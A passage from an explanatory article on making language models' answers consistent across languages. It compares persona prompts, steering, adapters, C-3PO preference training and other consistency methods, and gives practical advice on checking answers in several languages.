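| German | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The persona prompt worked best in all three languages, although none of the changes for Spanish was statistically significant. In a version of the test with more pairs of answers, the persona prompt slightly worsened the Spanish results, from 0.42 to 0.47.

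Steering did the most damage to results on ordinary facts, which needed no correction. One Bulgarian setting made results worse for 182 subjects and better for only 36. The persona prompt and the adapters changed results on these facts very little.

For each language, Manev also wrote 50 everyday scenarios in English, with a choice between locally typical and English-centred options. Gemma chose the local option 33% of the time without any intervention and 86% of the time with a persona prompt. With steering or the adapter, it still chose the local option about 33% of the time, so the effects of these methods didn't carry over to new subjects.

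The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because a prompt to answer as a Bulgarian is close to an instruction to pick the Bulgarian option. Stating a nationality hardly made answers more consistent in the study by Resck and colleagues, where the task required knowledge of what was usual in the country concerned. A persona prompt can help a model choose between answers it has already learned, but it can't supply missing knowledge, and it may encourage stereotypes. Manev also mainly measured the distribution of answers, and a closer match to the Bulgarian answers is an improvement only if those answers are good.

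### Training a model to agree with itself

Resck and colleagues used preference training to make a model's answers agree across languages. Their method, C-3PO, needs no answer key because it uses the model's most common answer as the target.

Suppose a model asked to choose the most popular sport picks football in four languages, basketball in two and baseball in two. Training then treats football as the preferred answer in all eight. In the languages where the model chose basketball or baseball, training makes that choice less likely relative to football. In the four where it already chose football, training makes one of the other options, picked at random, less likely relative to football. The researchers skip a question if first place is tied or no two languages agree.

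They measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is how often the answers in two languages match, and P_e is how often they would match by chance. For Qwen2.5 3B, P_o was 0.48 and P_e was about 0.25, so κ was 0.23/0.75, or 0.31. After training, κ was 0.41, which corresponds to about 55% of answers matching.

| Model | Agreement (κ) | Answers that fit a stated nationality (%) | Accuracy on cultural questions (%) |
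|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.31 → 0.41 | 42.4 → 43.2 | 62.7 → 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 → 0.48 | 49.9 → 43.1 | 69.8 → 62.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 → 0.66 | 58.4 → 55.9 | 72.7 → 71.1 |

Llama became more consistent but lost almost eight points on the cultural questions in the last column. Those questions are in English and name the country, so the drop reflects lower accuracy and not a reasonable change in the country Llama assumes. A variant of the method with a softer form of consensus recovered most of the loss.

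The training questions didn't name a country, and the prompts used for the agreement scores in the table didn't state a nationality. Adapting to the prompt language is often appropriate when this information is missing, so part of the measured gain may be unwanted. Agreement also rose when the prompt stated a nationality, from 0.32 to 0.41 for Qwen, 0.42 to 0.47 for Llama and 0.62 to 0.66 for Gemma.

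They warn that someone could misuse consistency training to impose one culture's answers on every language. Their training did not noticeably favour any country, as no country's share of the answers changed by more than 1.2 points. They recommend using the method only when a stated nationality determines which culture's answer to expect, and checking the balance of countries in a model's answers before releasing it.

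### Comparing the consistency methods

Developers of consistency methods have usually tested them on their own choice of models and questions. Qi and colleagues compared four methods on the same data with three open models of four to eight billion parameters:

- *Matching the rankings* trains a model to put the possible answers in the same order in every language.
- *Following English* treats the model's English answer as the right one.
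- *Following the majority* favours the answer that most languages support.
- *Internal adjustment* leaves the model's parameters alone and shifts its activity in other languages towards its activity in English.

The table shows the lowest and highest change among the three models, in percentage points. Consistency here means RankC, which compares the full ranking of answers.

| Method | Consistency, simple facts | Accuracy, simple facts | Consistency, academic questions | Accuracy, academic questions |
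|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the rankings | +12.9 to +20.4 | +12.6 to +19.6 | +8.9 to +11.6 | +0.8 to +2.5 |
| Following English | +2.1 to +21.0 | +1.8 to +18.1 | +0.2 to +5.3 | −2.4 to −0.3 |
| Following the majority | +0.2 to +2.3 | +0.3 to +2.1 | +1.1 to +2.4 | −0.6 to +1.2 |
| Internal adjustment | −15.7 to −0.7 | −16.0 to −0.4 | about 0 | about 0 |

Matching the rankings was the only method that clearly improved consistency for every model on both kinds of question. Following the majority did little, probably because the majority answer was right only 39 to 60% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. (Internal adjustment worked on two languages at a time, while the other methods in the table trained on all the languages together.)

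The models improved mostly on the kind of question they were trained on. Training on simple facts hardly made them more consistent on academic questions. Training on common-sense questions with lettered options helped more on academic questions in the same format, where matching the rankings raised consistency by 4 to 7 points. The models may therefore have learned, in part, how to handle the format.

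Consistency is a poor goal by itself. In one case, internal adjustment raised a model's consistency on academic questions by 26.5 points but lowered its accuracy by 27.2. The model had started to choose the same answer letter nearly every time, whatever the question.

### Whether proper cultural differences survive

Qi and colleagues also tested the trained models on cultural questions that don't name a country, where the right answer can depend on the language of the question. If the training had pushed the models to give the same answer in every language, accuracy on these questions should have fallen.

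Matching the rankings lowered accuracy on GeoMLAMA by at most 2.6 points and sometimes raised it. On only the questions whose right answers differ between the two languages, the accuracy of a Qwen model trained on simple facts rose from 56.0% to 56.5% in Chinese and from 15.8% to 17.5% in Persian. With 60 questions, the Persian gain is a difference of one answer, and accuracy that low had little room to fall.

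Internal adjustment did much more harm, cutting accuracy on GeoMLAMA by 11 to 15 points after it was fitted on simple facts. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the method disrupting the model generally, since it also did badly on ordinary facts.

After training to match rankings, models were less accurate outside English in six of nine combinations of model and training data when they had to write their own answers to BLEnD's questions about everyday life. The drop was about half a point or less in four of those combinations, but Gemma 3 lost 2.2 and 4.3 points in the other two.

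The training may have preserved cultural differences mainly because it had little effect on answers to cultural questions. On GeoMLAMA, matching the rankings changed consistency by between −0.7 and +4.0 points, much less than on the questions used for training. Qi and colleagues trained only on questions that should have the same answer everywhere. C-3PO trained directly on everyday cultural questions, and Llama's cultural accuracy fell. Keeping such questions out of consistency training looks safer, but this conclusion is tentative because the two studies used different models and methods.

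### What a user or tester can do now

Someone who wants to check an answer about Ukraine can ask the question in both Ukrainian and English, several times each. Each attempt should be in a new conversation, because an earlier answer can influence a later one. The question should name the country and the date, and include any unusual name in its original spelling. The pattern of answers helps to show what is wrong, as in these examples for the hetman of 1918:

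| Answers | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Skoropadskyi every time in both languages | The model knows the fact, or repeats a common error | Check it if the answer matters |
| Skoropadskyi every time in Ukrainian, Petliura every time in English | The language changes the answer the model prefers | Check a local source, because more attempts won't settle it |
| A mixture of the two names in the same language | The model is unsure | Ask more times, then check the most common answer |
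| A different wrong name almost every time | The model probably lacks the fact | Give it a local document |

A good local source for this question would be a Ukrainian historical encyclopedia or an archive. A user who doesn't read Ukrainian can ask a chatbot with search to look for Ukrainian pages, quote the sentence that contains the answer and translate it. The user can also ask whether sources in other languages disagree, since the model may otherwise follow the page in the user's language without mentioning the conflict. Local sources can be partisan too on disputed subjects, so the user should check who published the source and what evidence it gives.

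To judge a remedy, testers should ask the same questions in both languages before and after the change, and count the answers lost as well as those gained. Native speakers should mark at least a sample of the answers, with separate marks for a wrong fact and for a right answer in the wrong language. The test should also include questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as the date on which the country commemorates the end of the Second World War, so that a model can't score well by giving everyone the same answer.
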